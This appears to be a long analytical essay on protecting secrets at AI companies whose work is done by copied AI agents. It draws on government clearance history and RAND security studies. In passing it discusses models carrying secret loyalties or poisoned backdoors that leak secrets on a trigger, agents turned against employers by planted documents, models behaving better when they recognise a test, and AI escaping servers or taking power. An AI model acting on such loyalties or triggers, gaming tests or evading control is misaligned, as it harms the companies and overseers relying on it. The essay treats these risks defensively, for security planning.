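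These calculations assume that each copy meets the trigger by accident, but an attacker who finds a text that works will try to show it to every copy. If the company sells access to the same model, the attacker can also practise on the public version until something works, and an instance that has been reset keeps no memory of the failed attempts. The human teams aren't fully independent either, because they share managers and password systems and receive the same phishing emails. The company can also repair a shared flaw in every copy by replacing one model, whereas it would have to retrain each of the ten teams.

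The company could also run different models in different compartments, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. But it would then have to use a weaker model for some of its most important work, and models trained on similar data might have similar flaws anyway.

### Fewer people who could leak, fewer who could object

If copied agents do most of the work on a secret project, fewer employees need to know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, cutting the group from 100 people to ten reduces the chance of at least one leak from 63% to just under 10%. But the smaller group is also less likely to report a project that is illegal or dangerous. If each person has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the same cut reduces the chance that anyone does from over 99% to 40%.

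This loss of witnesses is central to the argument in *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) that AI could let a small group seize power. A would-be dictator has traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. AI systems could take over their work, so leaders would need fewer people to cooperate, and a few people might have access to far stronger systems than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everybody. Every copy of the model would inherit the loyalty, so all the copies would share a flaw that someone had planted deliberately.

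*AI Behind Closed Doors* examines the problem inside AI companies, where the most advanced systems will be in use before the public sees them. The smallest group may have access to the most important information, under little oversight, and could gain power without outsiders noticing. Patel is enthusiastic about automated firms but expects them to widen the information gap between the AIs running a company, which would know everything, and its shareholders, who would know as little as they do now.

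One reply is that the agents themselves could be witnesses. If a thousand agents run a project, any of them could object, and developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup. The economist Bryan Caplan's criticism of Hanson suggests why this may not be enough. He argued on Econlib (2016) that employers would choose to copy the most uncomplaining workers, and in a second Econlib post he pointed out that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. An executive who controls a model's training has at least as much choice. A thousand copies of a docile model are also a weaker safeguard than a thousand people, because if one copy wouldn't object, the others probably wouldn't either.

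A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would also have to trust the AI. Having cut other people out, they couldn't easily use those people to control it, so an AI with its own aims could more easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else.

It seems better to separate access from oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes giving fewer people access to the strongest systems and using targeted transparency to tell selected outsiders what they need to judge the risks, but not how to build the systems. Few employees would know how a model was trained, while a board member or regulator would know that the project existed, who was directing it and how much computing it used. Those facts are usually much less valuable to a rival than the research. But the company should not be the only one deciding what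 the outsiders may report, as Anthropic largely was with METR's assessment.

Copying also makes possible a kind of inspector that no company could hire today. In *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines sealing copies of two people in a box, where one explains a secret to the other. The box is then erased, and the originals learn only a yes or no answer. A regulator could use an AI inspector this way to check whether a company was running projects that its board hadn't approved.

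The box can still leak information through the length of the conversation or the sources that the copies consult, Hanson notes, so he suggests a fixed running time and a single bit of output. Repeated use could also reveal too much, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which may be enough to identify a short recipe. Hanson would add an independent judge who could void the result if one copy threatened the other. For a company inspection, someone independent would also have to supply the inspector and check the hardware, or the company could arrange for the answer it wanted.

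### Secrets that rivals can find for themselves

Protecting secrets is worth less if a rival's agents can soon find the same secrets on their own. Patel forecasts instead that intellectual property will become more valuable. He argues that General Motors could run AI engineers as good as Tesla's, but without theft it still wouldn't have Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. Hanson expects innovation to matter less in an em economy than it does now, because more of the growth would come from adding workers and hardware, but he thinks it would still matter a great deal.

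Patel's example concerns a trained model and its data, which a rival can't reproduce by reasoning alone. A training recipe is more vulnerable to rediscovery. Suppose the recipe gives its owner an advantage of $10 million a month. If rivals need two years to find it, the secret is worth about $240 million, and if their agents find it in three months, it is worth $30 million. But if spending on training has grown fivefold, and the advantage has grown with it, those three months are worth $150 million. The total value of a secret could therefore rise or fall, because faster rediscovery shortens its life while growth in the industry makes each month of it more valuable.

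Rivals may also be using much the same AI researcher. If a company's model found the recipe, and the company sells access to that model, a competitor can use it to look for ways to make training cheaper. The model won't have the original team's results, but it may well suggest similar experiments. So an idea the model produced easily will probably be hard to keep from rivals, even if nobody leaks it.

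A hint can also become more dangerous as rediscovery gets easier. Suppose a rival has 1,000 ideas for making training cheaper, and each costs $100,000 to test. Testing them all would cost $100 million. If the rival learns only that the answer involves the order of the data, it might have just 20 ideas left to test, for $2 million. A remark that would once have been too vague to use could give a rival's agents most of what they need.

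A company could keep recipes that won't stay secret long on an access list for a few months, then let all its teams use them. Records of failed experiments should keep their value longer, since a rival can't work out the results by reasoning and would have to run the same experiments itself.

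## What government secrecy shows about need-to-know

US officials also have to decide how long a secret should last. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for classifying government information, requires them to name a date or event for its release. The default is ten years, and the usual limit is 25. An AI company's training recipe would rarely need to stay secret that long, but as with a state secret, many people must use it together, and any of them could take it outside the organization. The government has tried both tight compartments and wide sharing, and both have failed in serious, publicly documented ways.

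### How a person gets to read a secret

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) requires a background investigation before a government employee can see anything classified. Employees must also consent to let investigators see their bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records for as long as they have access and for three years afterwards. Investigators can use that consent only on certain grounds, such as wealth that the employee can't explain.

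Trained adjudicators then decide whether her history shows loyalty, honesty, discretion and freedom from conflicting allegiances. Guidelines from 2017 list thirteen areas of concern, including debts, foreign relatives and misuse of computers. Any doubt about her counts against giving her access, but an official who has significant doubt about whether information needs classifying must leave it unclassified.

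If she passes, the officials clear her for one of three levels, based on whether a leak could cause "damage" (confidential), "serious damage" (secret) or "exceptionally grave damage" (top secret). Her level can't be higher than her work requires. She needs separate approval for any work under a special access programme, a compartment that only a few senior officials can create, and only when the threat is exceptional and ordinary clearance isn't enough.

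Even then she has no right to read any particular file. The colleague who holds it must check her clearance, judge whether her task requires the file, and challenge her if the request looks unfounded. So ordinary employees decide need-to-know case by case, and they usually know something about the work. Her access should end when she no longer needs the file.

For decades the government re-examined cleared staff every few years. It has been replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records for new entries. An alert is useful only if somebody deals with it, and recent reports raise doubts about whether that happens. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, September 2026) describes contractors pressing DCSA, the main clearance agency, for data on how it resolves alerts. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed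 in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, September 2026) covers an inspector general's findings, which the Homeland Security Department disputed. DCSA is also turning to AI for background checks. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official said the AI would make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the matter to a human.

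Insider-threat programmes also monitor what people do at work, including on their computers. They became a general requirement in 2011, after a very large leak.

### One big compartment at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, wanted each person to know everything they needed for their job and nothing more. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. The rule worked well for plant operators, who could turn a dial correctly without knowing why.

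Need-to-know worked less well when the missing knowledge turned out to matter. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing enriched material in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The Army had not told them that water slows neutrons, which makes much smaller amounts of uranium dangerous. Nobody at the plant could have asked for this information, because they didn't know it existed. Need-to-know rules depend on someone recognising the need, which is often hardest in research.

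Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted that its scientists discuss the whole problem with one another. Groves disliked this but accepted a compromise that in effect made the laboratory one large compartment. Scientists could attend a weekly colloquium on progress across the divisions, but the Army censored their mail and restricted their travel.

Klaus Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team, after Groves had accepted British assurances about its members. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Open discussion probably helped him understand the parts he didn't work on. But he was working on implosion, the method that made the plutonium bomb possible, so he would have learned some of the most valuable secrets even under Groves's strictest rule. Compartments limit how much a trusted spy can take, but they can't protect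 the secrets he needs for his own job.

The laboratory also finished the bomb in a little over two years. We can't know how much of that speed came from openness, because nobody can rerun the project with Groves's rules applied throughout. But an AI company that lets its researchers talk freely behind strong outer security is making the same trade-off Oppenheimer did, accepting the risk of a spy like Fuchs in exchange for research that may go faster.

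### From sharing too little to sharing too much

In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get either man onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI analyst then kept a criminal investigator out of the search for al-Mihdhar, apparently because she misread the rules on sharing intelligence. Both men were on the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11.

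The 9/11 Commission blamed incentives as well as rules for agencies' failure to share intelligence. Officials risked prosecution or dismissal if they shared too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. The commission wanted agencies to replace their need-to-know culture with one of need-to-share. In the following years, the government put far more intelligence onto networks that staff with clearances in many agencies could search.

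By late 2009, Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, could open military reports from Afghanistan and diplomatic cables from embassies worldwide. Manning copied nearly half a million reports on the two wars and about 250,000 cables, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* says WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. Manning had no need for most of this material, and the need-to-know rule still applied, but the network checked only for the right clearance, which Manning had.

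In October 2011 the White House issued Executive Order 13587, which made agencies set up insider-threat programmes and report each year on how well they followed the rules. A White House fact sheet traced the reforms to a committee formed after the WikiLeaks disclosures. According to *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*, the committee overseeing the work chose its first priorities in 2012, including removable storage, anonymous use of networks, access control and audit.

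These were sensible priorities, but Edward Snowden got past the controls the next year. Snowden worked for a contractor of the National Security Agency and had been a system administrator. System administrators keep computers running and can often open files that aren't meant for them. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he had removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. He used software to collect them, and one person would need about twelve working years to read that many at a minute each.

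After Snowden's leak, the NSA's director said the agency would require two people for some administrative work and cut its system administrators by about 90%, mostly through automation. An AI company might well do the same, since replacing an administrator with a program removes a person who could leak. But older automation followed a fixed script, while an AI agent that repairs servers needs many of the permissions Snowden had and can understand the files it finds. The two-person rule therefore remains relevant, though a second approver running on the same model would be a weak check because both copies could fail in the same way.

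Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, also worked in computer support. He posted classified documents, including material on the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He took far fewer documents than Manning or Snowden. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence that his job didn't require, and supervisors had told him to stop. An Air Force investigation found that some of the people who knew the most had deliberately not reported it, and the service disciplined 15 people.

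Unlike Fuchs, these three mostly took material they had no need to read. That is encouraging for a company with AI agents, because software can compare each file an agent opens with its assigned task. This check does little against an agent whose task requires the secret.

### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something the separate items don't. This is called classification by compilation. For example, a list of fuel deliveries, a duty roster and a road closure notice may each be harmless but together reveal the date of a military exercise.

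In 1979, the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, who wrote it, said he had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case months later, after other publications had printed similar material. The work took Morland months, and few people would have had the patience for it.

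An agent with access to a company's ordinary documents could do the same in an afternoon. For the data-ordering recipe, it might find an invoice for rating training examples by difficulty, a budget in which training costs fall by a fifth, and a calendar entry for a meeting called "sequence results". Each of these might be open to the whole company, so a colleague's agent could put them together while answering an honest question about costs.

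The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of documents. With n documents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A person who reads 20 documents has seen 190 pairs, while an agent that reads 10,000 has seen about 50 million. If only one pair in ten million reveals a secret, the person will almost certainly see none and the agent will see about five.

Access labels don't solve the problem of compilation. The combined result should have a stricter label than any of its sources, but under Denning's union rule a result drawn from unlabelled documents has no label either. Somebody therefore has to read the combined content and decide how to label it. The government can mostly leave this to officials because people read slowly and dangerous combinations are rare. A company whose agents read everything would have to check for dangerous combinations routinely. It could limit how many documents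 one instance reads on a task, or have a sealed instance search for revealing combinations before other agents get access. The second method might work quite well, but its list of findings would be one of the most sensitive documents in the company.

The Pentagon may soon have some experience of this. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to use an AI-backed Air Force system for classification decisions. It would replace a manual process with high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The memo that ordered the pilot criticized "trapping vital data in stovepipes", or silos. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, thought that automation could reduce mislabelling. But an adversary can infer secrets by combining separately released pieces of information,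 and faster declassification would supply more of them.

Anyone in government who summarises classified documents must carry their markings forward and list the sources, much as Denning's rule requires. But the order also tells writers to mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, to put a small classified part in an addendum so the rest can circulate. An agent working with labelled secrets could write its reports the same way, which would help with label explosion, provided that it produced the open part without using the restricted sources.

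### Clearing an agent

People in intelligence agencies already worry that an all-knowing assistant would undermine compartments. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst working on Iraq could ask for the names of informants in Asia. Raymond has a commercial interest here, because his company prepares documents for the alternative, in which the assistant retrieves only from a library of what the analyst may see. But his objection agrees with the theory of labels. The library limits what the agent can read, and the agency still has to decide whether to trust the agent with that material.

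An investigation of an agent would have to cover its training: which data went in, who could change it, and whether anyone tampered with the weights. One investigation could serve every copy, whereas clearing 30,000 people, about the number of agents Anthropic had at work on its main research platform, would take an enormous effort. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so at least part of the investigation would have to be repeated for each new version. It also wouldn't cover the notes and tools that affect how an instance behaves.

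A company that buys its model from a supplier may not have the training records. US agencies normally accept one another's clearances, which saves a lot of work. Groves accepted British assurances about Fuchs for similar reasons.

Adjudication is harder to apply to a model. A model has no foreign relatives or gambling debts, and nobody knows how to establish that it is loyal in the sense the 1995 order intends. The closest equivalent to coercion is probably a document containing instructions that turn the agent against its employer. Testers can try thousands of such documents on a model and erase its memory after each attempt, which no agency could do with a human applicant. The model might still recognise a test and behave better than usual.

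Even honest test results can't rule out leaks. If a model completes 10,000 realistic tests without leaking, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it leaks in fewer than about three in 10,000 similar tasks. At that rate, 30,000 agents each doing ten such tasks a day could still leak up to about 90 times a day. A company would need far more tests, or other barriers, before it could give one model access to all its secrets. If it treated every doubt as a reason to deny access, as the government does, it would probably have to reject every current model for its most sensitive work.

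Clearance levels fit agents better. The 1995 order allows access for a single project, expiring on a fixed date or after a specified event. It also allows temporary access to a higher level for up to 180 days, limited to specific information listed in writing. Both arrangements are exceptions for people but could be the norm for an instance.

Special access programmes are meant to admit a reasonably small number of people, and it isn't obvious how to count agents. If a programme with 40 staff uses 1,000 instances of one model, it has only one more model to vet, but its documents now sit in memory in 1,000 more places. The people who maintain the servers and read the logs can also get at those documents, even if they aren't on the access list. A company should probably count models, instances and people separately, because limiting one doesn't limit the others.

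Software would decide who needs to know, instead of a colleague. It won't get tired or do favours for friends, but it also won't detect that a request makes no sense unless someone has told it what the task is. An agent holding a file could ask the requesting agent why it needs the file, as a person should, but agents trained to be helpful may accept the answer too easily.

Governments also try to deter leaks with punishment. People with clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement and know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison. Fuchs was sentenced to 14 years, Manning to 35 (later commuted) and Teixeira to 15. An AI instance that is about to end anyway has little to lose. A developer can withdraw or retrain a model that leaks, which prevents a repeat, but nobody has shown that the prospect of this deters models from leaking in the first place.

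The company can instead hold a person responsible for each agent. In October 2026, Collins reported in *It's 100 percent a national security threat* that an Accenture contractor had given an AI agent access to a secure Pentagon network, and that data had then gone to a website considered high-risk. In cases like this, someone can be disciplined. But the sanctions in Executive Order 12968 apply to employees who allow access "knowingly and willfully", and someone who lends an agent a password may do so without thinking. A company's rule would need to cover carelessness and require a named owner for every agent, including those started by other agents.

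Agents have their clearest advantage in continuous vetting, because a company can log everything they do. If an agent did what Teixeira did, the company could catch it within minutes. Somebody would still have to act on the alert, and 30,000 agents can produce many alerts. If the company uses another AI system to sort them first, as the clearance agency plans to do with background checks, it has to vet that system too.

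### Where the comparison breaks down

The known cases are a poor sample of all leaks. Manning and Snowden wanted the public to see what they had taken, and Teixeira posted his documents where strangers could copy them. Fuchs gave his secrets to the Soviet Union, which kept quiet, and he was exposed only because American codebreakers read old Soviet messages years later. Theodore Hall, another Soviet source at Los Alamos, was never prosecuted, and most people first heard of him in the 1990s. A rival that obtains an AI company's recipe will also keep quiet, so the spies who matter most to such a company are probably the least well documented.

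Successes are also missing from the record, because an agency can rarely publish how its compartments protected a secret. Officials also have reasons to hide failures. Lauren Harper argues in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that excessive classification keeps lawmakers and the public from judging whether the government's conduct is lawful or effective. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. No similar general rule limits what a company's executives keep from their own staff.

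Companies also lack many of the state's powers. They can't demand years of access to an employee's bank records or threaten espionage charges, though they can hire people the government has already cleared, as the research institute RAND proposes for some AI security work. But companies can log, test and reset their agents in ways no government could with its staff. The history of clearances may therefore lead us to underestimate both how well companies can guard against human insiders and how much control they have over agents.

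The largest gap in the evidence is how much secrecy harms research. Agencies count leaked documents, but almost nobody counts the experiments that fail because someone couldn't see another team's result. Feynman gave one of the few measurements. Young technicians at Los Alamos ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing their purpose, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what the work was for, they solved nine in three months, about nine times the rate. Feynman had taken over the group at around the same time, so better management may explain part of the difference.

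An AI company could run that experiment properly. It could give 100 instances of one model the same research problem, let half read only the files listed for the task and the other half read everything, and compare the results. Nobody could do this with people, who differ too much and can't forget the problem between attempts.

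## Expert assessments of how to protect weights and research ideas

Until a company runs that experiment, it has to guess how much secrecy hinders its research, and it knows little more about which protections work. The best public guidance comes from people who have defended or attacked similar systems. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies. A second RAND team, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, extended the work to algorithmic insights in July 2026. Ideas are much harder to protect than files. Agents make some of the advice easier to follow and some of it nearly useless.

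### Guarding one large file

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing an employee or seizing a building by force. It also sorted attackers into five classes, mainly by their resources. The weakest is an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, and the strongest is a state that puts 1,000 people and up to $1 billion into one operation. RAND defined five security levels to match these classes. A company at level three, for example, can probably stop criminal syndicates and its own disgruntled employees.

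Much of the advice depends on weights being large and stored in known places. A company should gather all copies onto a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Those who still have access should use the weights through software that runs the model without giving them the file, which is enough for most work. At level four, hardware also limits how fast data can leave. RAND considered level five impossible at the time. A year later, in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) estimated informally that most leading developers were finishing level two or getting solidly to level three.

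The experts disagreed about the two most important measures. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless only a few tens of people had access, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some called limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

### What a limit on outgoing data can stop

Simple arithmetic explains much of the appeal. Suppose a company lets data leave its servers at no more than one megabit a second. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a thief would need

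8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

In that time somebody may notice the theft, or the company may replace the model with a better one. But ten kilobytes of notes, which is several pages of text and enough for most recipes, would leave in

8 × 10⁴ ÷ 10⁶ = 0.08 seconds.

To make the notes take 93 days as well, the company would have to slow the connection to one bit every 100 seconds. At that speed, an honest answer of 100 characters would take 22 hours to arrive.

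The limit can also be hard to use for protecting weights. A public service that sends text to a million users at once, at 200 characters a second each, sends out a terabyte every 83 minutes. A cap of one megabit a second would shut the service down. The cap makes more sense for a research cluster with few users, which may partly explain why the experts disagreed.

Dean made a similar comparison in *Security Forecast* (2025) for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research by the end of 2027. Dean wrote that two terabytes of weights is about a million times as much data to steal as a kilobyte of secrets, but the correct ratio is two billion.

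RAND left research ideas out of its 2024 study partly because an engineer can carry a model's architecture out of the building in their head, and many more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. *Lock Down the Labs*, an early call for tighter security in Situational Awareness, argued that companies couldn't wait until they had weights a foreign state would want, because they were already developing the secrets behind those weights.

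### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied this harder problem through a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed separately. They used worksheets to judge which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers converted these yes-or-no judgments to a five-point scale, then compared attack scores with defence scores to find levels that were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts.

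The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Four of the new ones involve people watching or talking: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing out secrets in friendly conversation. The other two are former employees and poisoned training data. Looking over shoulders often works. The team cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts.

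How hard an insight is to guard depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. The data-ordering recipe is hard to guard on the first three counts because it is tiny, everyone who runs the training code needs it, and it is stored in code, notes and people's heads. It is harder for outsiders to infer, since a finished model shows no obvious sign of the order of its training data.

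A thief also gains more from an idea that transfers well to other models and stays useful for longer. Valuable ideas are not necessarily easier to protect. Workshop participants thought an idea as simple as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes spying through people and employees saying too much at a conference. They also thought even amateurs could trick employees or exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems, former staff and compromised software packages.

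The panel was small and weighted toward security. It included three specialists in human intelligence and eight in security engineering or leadership, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel therefore probably knew more about how secrets leak than about how restrictions would affect a research team. It also met when Claude still led almost none of Anthropic's research. The team says the full feasibility scores are in an appendix, but they aren't there, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed about each attack. For these reasons, the list of attacks is more useful than the ratings.

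### Dr. Chen asks about the recipe

The panel agreed strongly that compartments are the foundation for protecting insights. To show how they would work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has a recipe that saves a lot of computing. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, is choosing which data to prioritise and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. With almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. The table shows how the same request is handled at each of the five levels.

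| Level | Attacker it should stop | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | She opens the training team's files, as any employee can |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate with up to $1 million, or an insider | A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves it out, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between these compartments |
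| 4 | A state's standard operation, up to $10 million | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark unique to her copy, and software restricts any file she makes from it |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, up to $1 billion | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an office passes on her request, and two people carry the approved summary between buildings |

At level one, an attacker who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets the recipe. From level two up, the attacker gets only her team's material and the summary. Level four adds separate encryption keys for each compartment, so even an attacker with full control of her team's servers learns nothing more about the recipe. At level five, a spy would need a separate operation for every compartment.

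The example works because Dr. Chen's question is narrower than the recipe, which won't always be the case. If the secret were the data-ordering recipe, a useful answer might be that the method works best when a tenth of the examples are hard, which would reveal much of the secret. Dr. Chen also knows what to ask. The staff at Oak Ridge who had never heard that water made their uranium more dangerous would not have known to ask about it.

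### AI tools that know more than their users

AI tools can undo this separation even when nobody attacks them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a coding assistant that was trained on a company's whole codebase or can search all of it. The assistant has wider permissions than any of its users, so it may complete an engineer's line with code from a repository that the engineer can't open. An attacker with an ordinary account could exploit this. Security staff at leading AI companies also worried that someone could poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase or date, then copies secrets to a less secure place.

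From level two, a company should review sensitive material before training a model on it, and should use the resulting model only inside the same security boundary. If the boundary is the whole company, the speech team could still learn the recipe from the model without anyone breaking the rule. Under the theory of access labels, the boundary would include only people who may read everything the model was trained on.

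At level four, developers who work with sensitive insights may no longer use external coding assistants that send data to another company. This is a fairly small burden for an AI company, since it can use its own model. But the ban doesn't cover the in-house assistant, which is the assistant most likely to hold the company's secrets.

### The same question put to an agent

To go beyond RAND's scenario, suppose both teams use the same in-house agent, and Dr. Chen asks it her question instead of asking a colleague.

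At level one, the agent opens the training team's files and gives her the whole recipe within seconds. At level two, the protection is a manager and a team lead who think before they share. If the agent uses its own broad permissions, her question never reaches either of them. If it uses hers, it can't open the files and has to send her to her manager. The company's choice between these two settings probably matters more than any amount of security training for its staff.

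Level three suits agents quite well. One instance inside the training compartment can write the summary, a check can remove anything too revealing, and a second instance can deliver it to Dr. Chen. This could take minutes, while humans might take days. But the speed also makes it easier for Dr. Chen to ask more questions. A human researcher would tire of answering by her fortieth follow-up and start to wonder why she wanted to know. An agent will probably keep answering, and forty summaries that are each harmless may together reveal the recipe. The company would need to check both the individual messages and everything each compartment has learned in total.

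At level four, some of the technical measures stop working. The mark on Dr. Chen's copy may disappear as soon as an agent rewrites the text. A planted error, such as a slightly wrong setting in each person's copy, would survive rewriting and could still identify the source of a leak, but an agent might believe the error and waste a training run on it. Software that tracks where sensitive files go runs into label explosion once an instance has read the summary, because it then has to label everything the instance writes as sensitive.

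The advice in the two RAND studies conflicts at level five. Compartments at this level share no network or equipment, so each needs its own copy of the agent's weights. The advice for protecting weights, however, is to keep them in as few places as possible. A central server would need only one copy, but every compartment's secrets would pass through it. If the company has kept its secrets out of the weights, the extra copies seem the smaller risk.

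### Which measures still work on software

RAND's framework assumes that the people who know the secrets are employees. Some of its measures carry over to agents better than others.

| Measure | With employees | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreements (level 1) | Add a legal threat | Bind only the people responsible for the agent |
| Exit procedures (level 2) | Recover laptops and passwords, but not memories | Can remove everything, if the company also finds the agent's notes and logs |
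| Background screening (level 3) | Covers one person at a time | Tests of one model cover every copy, and so does any flaw they miss |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour (level 3) | Compares people with their own past | Has to compare a new instance with others doing similar work |
| Mandatory holidays (level 4) | Let a stand-in notice misconduct | A different model can take over for a week |
| Travel limits and on-site housing (levels 4 and 5) | Reduce contact with foreign recruiters | Have no direct use, but blocking outside messages has a similar effect |

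Agents remove some of the risks that worried the panel most, because they don't attend conference dinners or work on trains where other passengers can read their screens. But people still read what agents write, so the old measures remain necessary for those people.

Most of the attacks the panel considered feasible for amateurs also apply to agents. Agents hold passwords, install software packages, can be tricked and may run on badly configured systems. The exception is the risk from former employees, which doesn't apply if the company erases its retired instances.

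### Whether the protection is worth its cost

The 2026 panel argued most about measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture. Experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's ideas was worth the disruption. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned the value of soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

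Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on level five security, thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The reduction might be smaller with AI agents, because a company can keep an instance in one compartment for its whole existence without the problems of confining people who would rather travel and talk. The company still loses whatever it would have learned by combining ideas from different compartments, and no one on either panel could quantify that loss.

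There are better estimates of what the ideas are worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the annual gain at about sixfold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. He still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that a thief could save a lot of it by skipping the experiments behind an idea.

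These rates can be used to estimate roughly what a secret is worth. If a training run costs $600 million with last year's methods, a year of threefold progress cuts the cost to $200 million, and sixfold progress cuts it to $100 million. A rival who was a full year behind and stole everything would save $400 million or $500 million on that run. The theft would be worth less in practice, because companies publish some of their methods and a thief also needs the hardware, data and engineers to use the rest.

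A single recipe is worth much less. The data-ordering method cuts costs by a fifth, so the same money buys 1.25 times as much training. At a threefold yearly rate, the field as a whole makes that much progress in

ln 1.25 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.20 years, or about ten and a half weeks.

At a sixfold rate, it takes about six and a half weeks. Moving a team into an isolated building would make little sense to protect one such recipe, but it might to protect a steady flow of them. The faster the field moves, the more valuable a spy who stays in place becomes compared with a thief who gets in once.

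Dean forecast how companies would respond, drawing partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. The forecast uses separate security levels for weights and secrets. To reach a given level for secrets, a company must have a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of the most important ten kilobytes from the past month. Dean expected about 2,000 employees of the leading US developer to have broad access to such secrets through 2026. As AI took over the research in 2027, the company would cut that number to 200 and then to about 100. Even so, it would not reach the top level for secrets until 2028.

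Cutting the number of people with access helps less than one might hope. Dean assumes that at the peak about 1% of them are leaking to a rival state, as spies or under coercion. This figure is a guess based partly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, if each person's risk is independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of 200 employees is compromised, and still a 63% chance with 100. Dean assumes that the last spy loses access in the second cut, which would take good vetting or luck.

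Dean's forecast of access also counts only people, leaving out the AI agents whose work would make the staff cuts possible. Those agents would have to read many of the same secrets as the people they replaced. Dean separately estimates how likely AI systems are to break out of their servers, and Thiergart argues that companies should treat AI models as a new kind of insider.

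## Experiments on whether models and agents keep information apart

If AI models are a new kind of insider, as Thiergart argues, a company needs to know how much they remember and how well they keep a secret. Researchers can test this more directly than with human employees, by planting an invented secret in a model's training data or an agent's files and counting how often the model or agent reveals it. But most of the models tested are much smaller than the ones that now do AI research, and most of the workplaces in the experiments are fictional.

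### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored some of it:

bits stored = bits needed to write the text down without the model − bits needed with its help

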